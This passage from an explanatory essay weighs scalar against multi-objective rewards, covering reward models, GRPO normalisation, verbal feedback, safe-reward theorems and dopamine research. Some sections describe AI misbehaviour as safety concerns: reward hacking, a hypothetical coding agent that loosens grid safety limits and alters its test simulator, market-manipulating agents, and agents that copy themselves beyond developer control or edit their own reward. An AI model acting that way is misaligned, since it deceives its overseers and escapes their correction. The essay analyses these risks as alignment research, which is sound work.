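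| Comparisons used | Single score, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Attribute average, trained alone | Attribute average, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |

Each output improved the other. But the attribute ratings alone scored little above the 50 or so expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues blame the shortage of good attribute data, since careful ratings on several scales are harder to collect than simple choices. This complicates Vamplew and colleagues' claim that several rewards are easier to specify than one. The single choice produced the better reward model here, though several scales may be easier to describe to a worker.

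They also trained language models to maximise the scores and evaluated the results with a larger reward model. This tested for reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in its own reward model. With several earlier reward models, the score being maximised kept rising while the larger model's score stalled or fell. With the joint model, both scores rose. The language model did about as well when it maximised only the single score as when it maximised the average of both outputs. The attribute ratings therefore helped mainly while the reward model was learning, by training it to detect differences that a bare choice between two answers doesn't explain.

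These results have limits. In the RewardBench comparison, the joint model also learned from an extra dataset of 240,000 or 20,000 rated answers, so some of the gain may come from more data. The judge was itself a scalar reward model. The abstract's claim that a model with seven billion parameters beats one with 70 billion rests on scores of 89.0 and 88.8. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high single score guarantees a minimum average rating if the two kinds of judgement tend to agree. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a high-scoring answer could still be very helpful but far too long.

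This result is close to ideal for the scalar side. A better number existed, ordinary training had learned it badly, and the extra ratings helped to find it. The experiment also supports collecting a vector of judgements, as the critics can point out. The two positions are compatible, because designers can measure many things and still have the agent maximise a single number.

### Adding rewards without losing one

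Companies also train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the requested format. A popular algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), generates a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

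This division can erase information if the rewards are added first. Suppose each group has two answers, and each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1 for format and another for correctness. In one group, the worse answer gets 0 for both and the better one gets only the format reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the worse answer also gets 0 for both but the better one gets both rewards, so the totals are 0 and 2. After the division, the advantages are −1 and +1 in both groups, so training encourages the answer that is only well formatted as strongly as the one that is also correct.

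*GDPO* (2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, proposes to normalise each reward separately before adding them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to include the method, gives the formula. For reward k and answer i, the advantage is

Aₖ(i) = (rₖ(i) − μₖ) / σₖ,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. The algorithm adds these advantages and then rescales them across the whole batch. In the example, the better answer now gets +1 in the first group and +2 in the second, and the final rescaling preserves that ratio.

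NVIDIA's researchers report that their method consistently outperforms GRPO in their tests, and others have adopted it. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, with a second model checking each image on several points. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for an agent that searches for information, and combines the separate advantages in a weighted sum.

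None of this is evidence against scalar reward, because every answer still ends up with one number. Dividing by each group's spread caused the problem, not adding the rewards. The totals of 1 and 2 were different until that division. If the algorithm had only subtracted each group's average, the better answers would have had advantages of 0.5 and 1.

The new method also changes what the model is trained to prefer. Suppose that in a group of ten answers, one is correct and five others are well formatted, and that the designers value the two rewards equally. The correct answer and each well-formatted one then have a total reward of 1. The standard deviation is 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so normalising the rewards separately gives the correct answer 3 − 1 = 2 and each well-formatted one −0.33 + 1 = 0.67. Correctness gets more weight because correct answers are rare in this group.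 The weights would be different in another group or later in training. Designers may welcome this, because it directs learning towards whatever the model does least often, but the result is no longer the fixed weighted sum they specified. It is closer to the changing rewards that Zahavy and colleagues used, where each update follows a single number but no fixed one describes the whole process.

### Feedback in words

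People who compare two answers record only which is better, but in a written critique they can explain why. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, quote Sutton's reward hypothesis and argue that language models no longer need a scalar reward. In their example, one critic calls an answer redundant but correct, and another calls an answer compact but full of typos. Both critiques might be converted to a reward of 0.8, although they call for opposite changes. Luo, Liu and colleagues add that mixed or uncertain remarks have no obvious numerical value, and that rewards on easy and hard tasks are difficult to put on the same scale.

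Luo and colleagues collect answers and critiques, then train the model to produce each answer when given the prompt and the critique that answer received. The model learns which kinds of answer receive which kinds of critique. A user who wants a good answer includes the desired critique in the request, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact. In a second stage, the model generates answers to such requests, receives new critiques and trains on those as well. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments this method matched or surpassed strong scalar methods, including GRPO.

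The training never turns a critique into a reward. But the paper proves that the target policy maximises a scalar reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer would receive the desired comment. Suppose the original model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their chances of earning the comment are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06, 0.06 and 0.09, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. Maximising the expected logarithm of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9, with a penalty weight of 1, gives the same policy.

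The title is therefore true of the procedure, but the procedure does not refute the reward hypothesis. The method adds flexibility, because each requested comment corresponds to a different scalar reward and the model learns a family of rewards indexed by sentences. The model resembles the agent that took the tax office's weights as an input, except that the user can ask for brevity or warmth without anyone having listed these as objectives. If comments like the one requested were rare in training, though, the model has to extrapolate their meaning from what it has learned about language in general.

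*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that arranges training methods by how much of a critique they preserve, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even mistaken critiques. A scalar reward can be wrong too, but a model that has learned to follow every critique will also follow mistaken ones from users.

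## An agent told to collect pebbles: choosing a reward that is safe to maximise

Silver and colleagues argue against the view that only a carefully constructed reward could produce general intelligence. Their example is a reward of +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. Hardly anyone would endorse this reward, whereas companies that train language models look for a score that people would endorse. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to collect as many pebbles as it can may have to recognise and handle pebbles, find its way to beaches and learn how tides move stones. It may also have to persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent better collecting technology, or build a company.

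The example reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a superintelligent machine whose only job is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource to make more. Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising one reward without restriction may lead to complex, intelligent behaviour, but they call the approach "inherently dangerous".

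### A claim about ability and a claim about safety

Silver and colleagues predict what the pebble collector could learn to do, while the critics question whether anyone should want it to exist, so both can be right. The danger depends on the prediction, since an agent that only ever learned to pick up pebbles would be harmless. Silver and colleagues also write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal", because many different rewards would produce similar abilities. If so, an agent's intelligence is little evidence that its goal is good.

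Nobody has built either machine, and slides from McGill University describe the entire original article as a thought experiment. The critics complain that the article calls for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, without acknowledging the risks or saying which reward would serve human interests.

Vamplew and colleagues describe a much less dramatic potential harm, involving agents that store and trade locally generated electricity for households. An agent that maximises its own household's comfort and savings might submit bluff bids or manipulate the market, because its reward penalises neither.

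In both examples, the trouble comes from what the reward leaves out, not from its being a single number. The pebble collector's designers could subtract a penalty for injuries and still have one number. They could also give a fixed reward for holding at least 100 pebbles at the end of the year. The critics themselves mention satisficing, a remedy proposed by safety researchers in which the agent aims for enough instead of as much as possible. But an agent that only needed 100 pebbles might still take extreme measures to guard them, so the designers would still have to think about other objectives.

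### The case for separate objectives

The critics start from the point that it is fairly easy to list pebbles, injuries, coastal damage and broken laws as things that matter, but much harder to write one formula that gets the total right in every situation. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) add that designers could use several independently specified reward signals as a further safeguard. For instance, they could measure coastal damage both by satellite and by survey, so that an error in one would show up as a disagreement with the other.

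Separate objectives also help an agent explain its choices. Suppose the collector gets one point per pebble and loses 10 points per unit of damage. It can take 100 pebbles from a beach without damage, or 130 from a cliff with two units of damage. The beach scores 100 and the cliff 110, so the agent digs at the cliff. If it stored pebbles and damage separately, it can report that it accepted two units of damage for 30 more pebbles, and that it would have chosen the beach if the penalty had been more than 15 points per unit. An agent that stored only the totals can report only that the cliff scored higher.

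The critics also want an agent to consult people when it is unsure about a trade-off, as in their example of the parrot in the factory. Suppose the collector is 80 per cent confident that a unit of damage should count as a loss of 10 pebbles, but thinks the right figure might be 20. The cliff is worth 110 if the figure is 10 and 90 if it is 20. The average is 106, so without asking, the agent should dig. If it can ask first, it digs and gets 110 with probability 0.8, or leaves the cliff alone and gets 100 with probability 0.2, for an average of 108. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the total by less than two pebbles.

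However, this calculation uses a single number. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would also ask if its designers had told it that how much weight to give damage was uncertain and that people could supply the answer. An agent with a vector reward and fixed weights would have no reason to ask. Separate objectives make this uncertainty easier to state, but the agent defers to people because it is uncertain, whether its reward is a scalar or a vector.

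### Reviewing and adjusting

Vamplew and colleagues combine these advantages in what they call a review-and-adjust cycle. After multi-policy learning, the agent selects and carries out the policy that best fits the current utility function. An overseer, who could be a person or another AI system, then reviews the results. Incidents can trigger a review, but Vamplew and colleagues also want regular inspections.

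As the tax office's case showed, we need only another policy when priorities change, but a new objective may require changing the system itself. The cycle also covers errors in the agent's estimates. For example, if the collector predicted two units of damage but caused ten, it needs more training.

Designers already review scalar rewards in a similar way. *The reward problem* describes how Sony AI trained an agent to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its reward combined progress around the track with penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall and losing traction. The designers changed the reward after watching how the agent drove. They could do so because they knew the components, even though the agent was maximising their total. The critics' cycle adds a stock of policies learned in advance, which lets the overseer make some changes immediately.

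The sources the critics cite contain little experimental evidence that vector rewards make agents safer. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues report that, for some problems in their work on side effects, single-objective agents took much more time and effort to tune for safe behaviour than multi-objective ones. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of scalar and vector agents described earlier don't settle the matter, because they measured performance in games and on simulated robots, not harm.

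Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert report another result in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, from a toy problem called BreakableBottles. An agent that traded safety against performance cautiously but flexibly solved it faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold. But both agents had several objectives, so the test compares two ways of combining them. The cautious agent's rule gives diminishing credit for gains and rapidly growing penalties for losses. For example, the function 1 − e^(−x) has that shape, and turns a gain of 3 into 0.95 and a loss of 3 into about −19. No gain can be worth more than 1, so no quantity of pebbles would make up for three units of damage. The agent then adds the results for all its objectives, which again gives a single number.

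### Is this still a single objective?

A commenter on that post raised this point, asking whether an agent that computes a vector V and applies a function S to it is just pursuing the single objective S(V). One of the authors replied that the label was "semantic". In their work, the agent learns a value for each objective and combines these values only when it chooses an action. The author would not call that agent single-objective, but would if its designers had combined the objectives in the reward.

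The commenter then named two benefits that a single objective can't provide, however complicated it is. People can inspect V, and they can change S while the agent is running. Both benefits depend on keeping the components available, and neither requires preferences that one number can't represent. This is a better argument for vectors than the paperclip comparison, because designers lose both benefits when they keep only the total.

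Under the post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, another commenter agreed that AI systems need a lot of information about human values, but asked why splitting the reward into channels was a particularly interesting way to supply it. One of the three replied that influential researchers are likely to try to reach AGI through reinforcement learning, without claiming that it is the best route. If they do, the author argued, only separate objectives give any chance of an AGI that serves human interests. Designers could also treat several ethical theories as separate objectives and have the agent look for a compromise where the theories disagree, but they would still need a rule for deciding which compromise is best.

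A third commenter thought the original article so reductionist that one could replace "reward" with "physics" and keep all its arguments. The same commenter objected, more usefully, that Silver's group show little interest in the structure of actual reward signals. That criticism applies to the pebble example, where the argument about intelligence hardly depends on what the agent is rewarded for, even though the choice of reward matters a great deal for the safety of people living near the beach.

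### Objectives that are missing or badly measured

A vector reward can leave something out just as a scalar can. Suppose the collector's reward has components for pebbles, injuries and coastal damage, but none for nesting birds. If clearing the nests yields one more pebble and leaves the other components unchanged, clearing them Pareto-dominates leaving them alone. Every weighting that gives pebbles positive weight will then favour clearing the nests, so even an agent that learned the best policy for each such weighting would have no policy that spares the birds.

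Listing an objective doesn't ensure that the designers measure it properly. If they count injuries from hospital records, the agent can improve its score by keeping injured helpers away from hospital. This is reward hacking again, with a hand-written reward instead of a learned one.

Smith and colleagues argue that a wider range of objectives reduces the problem because each one limits the harm an agent can do in pursuit of the others. For example, an agent that maximised only human happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage, but an objective for autonomy would count against that. Adding a second objective helps when it covers what the first one missed. It would not help the birds unless one of the objectives happened to score lower when they lost their nests.

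Smith and colleagues also acknowledge several problems with their own approach. The number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, so it isn't clear that a multi-objective agent's behaviour is easier to predict. Designers have to put the objectives on suitable scales, or one may dominate the rest. An agent whose values conflict strongly might have an incentive to modify or remove some of them. An agent with many objectives and very cautious settings might never act, although Smith and colleagues suggest that this could be a good moment for it to ask a person.

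### How much information does a safe reward need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take a mathematical approach to the same worry. They ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences before it could safely maximise the result. In their model, the designers' true preferences give each outcome a number from −1 to 1. The agent doesn't know these numbers, so it maximises a proxy, which is a stand-in built from whatever the designers have told it. The main assumptions are as follows:

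- The proxy scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist.
- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then learns everything about the environment and finds the best policy for the proxy.
- Each outcome's true value is independent of every other's, so learning that one is good tells the agent nothing about the rest.
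- Knowing which outcomes are within reach says nothing about which are good.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as expected performance below a threshold, which they set between the performance of two robots. One has random, untrained controls and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function. It may rearrange the whole world to suit that function, which is likely to be far worse.

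Their main theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

information in the proxy ≥ D / p.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome makes this highest. The other quantity, D, depends on the threshold t and on a benchmark b, which is the expected value of maximising the best random reward function plus half the standard deviation:

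D = t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Roughly, D increases with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for most outcomes being out of reach, so the designers need to identify many safe ones in case the first isn't available.

Suppose t is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least four billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. If each comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, the designers would need four billion comparisons, ten thousand times as many as in the larger of the two sets Zhang and colleagues used to train their reward models.

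### How far the theorem reaches

Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far higher. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe plan might need millions or billions of them. But D concerns the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe a particular one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to pick one out, however long its complete description is. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, and nobody knows whether they are.

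The assumption that outcomes have independent values is also very strong, since people who dislike one oil spill usually dislike others. A second theorem therefore groups equally good outcomes together and replaces p with the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable in the same environments. That seems doubtful for broad groups. The collector may have an excellent chance of producing some sequence of events in which nobody gets hurt, even if it has almost no chance of producing any particular one. If p is one half, the bound in the earlier example falls from four billion bits to eight bits.

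The paper's abstract claims that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. Its conclusion qualifies this by noting that companies often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising a consequentialist objective, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

The paper defines rewards as single real numbers and doesn't discuss vectors, but its central argument appears to apply to both. Suppose the designers supply a vector for each outcome and any rule for combining the entries. Judged by the designers' true preferences, the agent's best use of that information is to estimate each outcome's true value and maximise the expected total. That estimate is one number per outcome, so the theorem limits what the agent can achieve with it. A vector could still help if it let people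 convey more information with the same effort, as when they rate an answer on several scales instead of choosing between two answers.

The theorem assumes that the designers' true preferences have a scalar form. It doesn't define what would count as catastrophic for designers with strict safety priorities that no single number can represent.

The paper also describes how an agent might exploit two objectives at once. A coding agent manages a power grid's software, and its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures look good while the risk of a huge blackout grows, and reporting them separately would not reveal that risk. Designers could prohibit these two tricks once they had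 thought of them, but the paper argues there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

### Less capable agents and moderate pressure

In a third, more encouraging theorem, Marklund and colleagues add a penalty to keep the agent close to policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designers' preferences. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can then improve on those policies. They call the result Goldilocks' law because the optimisation pressure must be neither too weak nor too strong.

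Suppose, with invented figures, that an untrained pebble collector stays idle with probability 0.9, collects from the beach with probability 0.1, and finds a way to dig up the whole coast with probability one in ten million. The proxy scores for these policies are 0, 1 and 10, but their true values are 0, 1 and −100. Under the penalty, each policy's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

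| Pressure λ | Chance of digging up the coast | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.0014% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 97% | −97 |

With the same proxy, moderate optimisation pressure makes the agent more useful, but strong pressure makes it disastrous. The theorem guarantees only that some proxy and some level of pressure will work. It doesn't provide a method for finding them, and a weaker agent also achieves less.

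Marklund and colleagues therefore recommend research on rewards that change as the agent acts. The agent could get feedback from people on what they see, ask them about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn what they want from its surroundings. This would remove the assumption that the designers fix the proxy in advance, but the paper leaves open when it would prevent catastrophe. The critics' review-and-adjust cycle also removes that assumption, as would a scalar reward that people could correct.

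### Silver and Sutton's later position

Silver and Sutton proposed a reward of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint book chapter. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. According to *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), these agents' rewards would come from what happens in the environment instead of from judgements people make in advance.

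People would still set the goals. Jikguard's *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit* reports an example in which a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, and the reward function combines measurements such as heart rate and sleep. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the safety argument. Agents in continuous contact with the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and user feedback could refine their reward functions. Real-world steps such as medical studies would also slow reckless progress because they take time.

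The fitness example is closer to the critics' proposal than the pebble example was. The agent still maximises one number, but that number combines several measurements in a way that can change with the user's wishes. The critics would give the agent the measurements and the rule for combining them, whereas Silver and Sutton would give it a reward that already combines them. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues recall that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Since the agent could presumably observe heart rate and sleep anyway, the practical difference between the two designs may be small.

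The feedback can also reveal problems that the separate measurements miss. The agent could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart, and sedatives, which lengthen sleep. Both measurements would improve without the user becoming any fitter. If the user complained of feeling sluggish, the reward could change. But a user's satisfaction is another measurement that the agent could learn to manipulate, for instance by flattery.

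Silver and Sutton describe a high-level objective for the user's goals and a lower-level function that selects and combines signals from the environment. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, objects that they don't explain which signals should become rewards, or which should prevail when two conflict. Multi-objective researchers have long asked the second question. If early-morning training lowers the user's heart rate but shortens their sleep, for example, someone still has to decide how much sleep the lower heart rate is worth.

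### Mistakes that come too late to correct

A longer reply, *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), agrees that future agents will learn mainly from experience but argues that the safety plan will fail. It describes how developers already handle an agent that misbehaves. They watch it, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by spinning in circles. Its designers could fix that by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course.

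The author expects this method to keep working for a while, and thinks developers can use it to train current systems not to lie or cheat flagrantly. The method fails when the first serious mistake is irreversible. If an agent copies itself to a computer outside its developers' control, or edits its own reward function, giving it a better reward afterwards may have no effect.

Even a correct reward might not prevent such a plan. Many reinforcement learning agents judge plans by a learned estimate of future reward, called a value function. Training makes the estimate accurate for familiar situations, but it may be wrong for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. The author compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug they have never tried because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, even though it would feel rewarding. Underestimating the reward protects them, but an AI agent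 could just as easily overestimate the reward of a plan that its designers would hate.

These objections apply to the critics' cycle too. A multi-objective agent learns a value for each objective, and any of those values may be wrong in a new situation. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for them to understand. They argue that oversight is still worth attempting and that separate objectives would make it more transparent, but don't claim it would guarantee control. The 2025 reply contains no complete solution either. Its author says nobody else has one, but guesses that one probably exists.

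## Animals with many drives: does one reward explain them?

Silver and colleagues apply the same hypothesis to squirrels, suggesting that a squirrel's behaviour can be understood as maximising satiation, the opposite of hunger. Vamplew and colleagues answer that mammals also have innate goals such as quenching thirst and finding social and sexual contact, and that none of these is the main one. Even a single nutrient can involve several signals. How much an animal values the salt it eats depends on its taste receptors, signals related to swallowing and digestion, and detectors of salt concentration in the blood.

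Besides satiation, Silver and colleagues mention survival time, pain and reproductive success as quantities that a squirrel might maximise or minimise, and they expect each to produce similar abilities. So the two sides disagree less about hunger than about whether any single quantity is enough, and the answer depends on what "can be understood as" means.

### Behaving as if, and computing

Light passing from air into water takes the quickest route, although the light doesn't calculate travel times. Similarly, a squirrel might behave as if it were maximising one quantity, whatever happens in its brain. This is the as-if claim. The mechanism claim is that the squirrel's brain computes one quantity and learns from it.

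Either claim could be true without the other. Several brain circuits, each serving one need, might together produce behaviour that looks as if it maximises a single quantity. Or a brain might compute a single reward but learn from it so badly that its behaviour doesn't maximise anything. Silver and colleagues' wording suggests the as-if claim, whereas much of the biological evidence from Vamplew and colleagues is about mechanism.

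The as-if claim is also easy to make trivially true, because any fixed way of behaving maximises a reward for behaving that way. It is informative only if a fairly simple function, chosen in advance, predicts choices that were not used to construct it.

### One drive from two needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a function. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near their ideal values, or setpoints. If hᵢ is the current value of variable i and hᵢ* is its setpoint, the animal's drive is

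D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive, D(before) − D(after).

Suppose an animal has two needs, hunger and thirst, each measured as the distance from its setpoint. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square root of hunger⁴ + thirst⁴. A meal reduces hunger by 1, and a drink reduces thirst by 1.

| Hunger | Thirst | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink |
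|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.93 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 4.93 |

A meal is worth twelve times as much to the hungry animal in the second row as to the one in the first. The animal in the third row is as hungry as the one in the second, but the meal is worth less to it because severe thirst makes food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments that show both effects. For instance, rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

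Vamplew and colleagues accept that part of the brain's prefrontal cortex may represent something like a common currency for different rewards, but object that its exchange rate with each need changes with context. The exchange rate in the table also changes, from 89 drinks per meal in the second row to 89 meals per drink in the fourth, but the function stays the same. A changing exchange rate therefore rules out a fixed weighted sum of meals and drinks, but not a single reward that depends on the state of the body. Silver and colleagues' framework treats the body as part of the environment, so the reward can depend on it.

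Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share a reward signal because pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. But one drive function can cover both if a burn raises the drive within a second and a missed meal raises it over a day. The animal then gains more by dealing with the burn at once. So having many drives, even ones that work at different speeds, doesn't refute the as-if claim.

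### Why the animal should stay well on the way

Because each reward is a difference between two levels of drive, the rewards telescope, as the taxi's did. An animal that lets its drive rise from 0 to 9 and brings it back to 0 the next day receives −9 and then +9. Its total is 0, the same as if it had stayed well throughout. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is −9 + 8.1 = −0.9, so staying well is better. More generally, if the drive stays within bounds over an endless life,

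Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so a policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted drive. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence and conclude that animals must discount future rewards to remain stable. That conclusion depends on how they define reward. If the reward at each step were −D instead, time spent far from the setpoint would lower the total reward even without discounting.

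The theory also covers actions animals take before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalyse, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that learned from drive reduction acquired the same anticipatory response. This is moderately good evidence for the as-if claim, though the simulation involved only one variable and Keramati and Gutkin built it after the results were known.

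Animals don't always do what most reduces their needs, however. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from taste and other sensations in the mouth. Animals may therefore seek saccharine, which contains no calories, because its taste leads them to overestimate its benefit. If so, learning is driven by an estimate of what the body needs, and that estimate can be wrong.

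### Do lethal limits resist a single number?

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) raise a more careful objection in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They agree that the number of drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed drive function can combine them. In their view, the problem is the form of the drives. Body temperature, blood acidity and similar variables have lethal limits, so a drive is more like a minimum standard to meet than a quantity to maximise. They compare an animal to an agent that must gather food "while keeping risk within a survival budget", and point out that such a goal can violate the independence and continuity axioms.

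A squirrel with such a budget would reverse its choices in the same way as the chemical plant with its emissions limit. Suppose the squirrel must keep its daily risk of death at or below 5 per cent. Foraging carries a 2 per cent risk in a wood and an 8 per cent risk in an open field, which yields more food. The squirrel normally chooses the wood. But if there is an even chance that a storm will confine it safely to its nest, foraging in the field on dry days carries an average risk of only 4 per cent, so it switches to the field.

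Evolution would probably not favour this rule. Suppose a squirrel that survives the day can expect 3.1 more young if it fed in the wood and 3.25 if it fed in the field. The wood gives 0.98 × 3.1 ≈ 3.04 expected young, and the field gives 0.92 × 3.25 = 2.99. The wood is therefore better on any dry day, however likely the storm was. The average number of young isn't always the right measure, because a type of animal whose members behave differently from one another may outlast one whose members could all die in the same harsh winter. Hamidi and Deacon's argument would be stronger if they showed that animals follow such budgets.

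A lethal limit differs from a budget because it applies to what actually happens to the body. Keramati and Gutkin give the example of a body temperature above 45°C, from which an animal can never recover, however cool it was the day before. A reward of 1 for each day alive and 0 after death accounts for such a limit, and an animal that maximised its expected total would satisfy both axioms. It would accept some risk of death for enough extra days of life, as animals do whenever they leave their nests to feed.

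Learning about lethal limits is harder than representing them, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint and chose at each step whether to move one unit closer or further away, without knowing at first which was better. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from the setpoint, because an agent that moved outwards usually turned back early and learned that moving away was bad. The simulation didn't include death, but if the lethal limit had been 60 units, at least one agent would have died, so real animals may also need some inborn fear of extremes.

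Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and there is no fact about which is better. That may be so, but the reward hypothesis concerns the goals of one agent, and no animal has to choose which species to be. An individual animal's preferences could still be incomplete, but differences between species don't show that they are.

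### What dopamine neurons report

The best-known evidence for the mechanism claim concerns dopamine, a chemical released by some midbrain neurons. According to the standard theory, these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If the animal expects 5 and gets 8, the error is +3 and it raises its expectation. If it gets 5, the error is zero and it learns nothing. A single error signal sent throughout the brain would suggest that the brain combines food, water and all other rewards into one quantity before it learns.

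Vamplew and colleagues reply that an error signal isn't a reward signal. They add that even if one chemical carried the error for every kind of reward, the brain would still be serving many objectives, because the same signal drives learning about all of them. The distinction between error and reward is correct, but it doesn't refute the mechanism claim. If the brain computed one error from the combined value of food and water, it would be learning from one quantity, as Silver and colleagues' argument requires.

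Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine signals prediction errors at all. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, found that dopamine in one reward-related region tracked how noticeable an event seemed, regardless of whether it was good or bad, and resembled a prediction error only in some reward tasks. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, support the standard theory that dopamine does signal these errors.

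Dopamine neurons also appear to differ from one another. Ben Engelhard and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze while towers appeared on both sides. A mouse earned water by turning towards the side with more towers. The team recorded 303 dopamine neurons from 20 mice. Some responded to the mouse's position, and others to the direction it was facing or to towers on one side, but their responses to the water were much more alike. The Transmitter reports that the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw had expected the standard theory to explain these recordings, but that it could not.

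Daw, Engelhard and colleagues therefore proposed that each neuron encodes part of the prediction error. Suppose the mouse expects 0.5 units of reward because of the towers and another 0.2 because of its position. The water is worth 1, so the standard prediction error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If a tower neuron and a position neuron each receive half the reward signal, the first encodes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second encodes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. These values differ, but they add up to the standard prediction error.

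To test this model, the researchers trained an artificial network on a simplified version of the maze for about 130,000 trials. Its 64 error signals differed from one another during the run and became similar when the reward arrived, much like the signals from the mouse neurons. The model also predicted that a tower would produce a stronger response when it supported the side already in the lead, because it then made a reward more likely. The researchers found this in the mouse recordings, which suggests that the neurons were not simply reacting to the sight of a tower. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports that visual dopamine signals in another group of mice fit the model but could instead come from a separate visual pathway.

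The feature-specific model doesn't support keeping objectives separate, though Hamidi and Deacon cite it as evidence for doing so. The mice worked for only one kind of reward, water, so the experiment can't show whether the brain keeps several kinds apart. The vector in the model consists of different reasons to expect that water. The model is compatible with a single reward and, in its basic form, is mathematically equivalent to the standard theory.

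### One learner for each need

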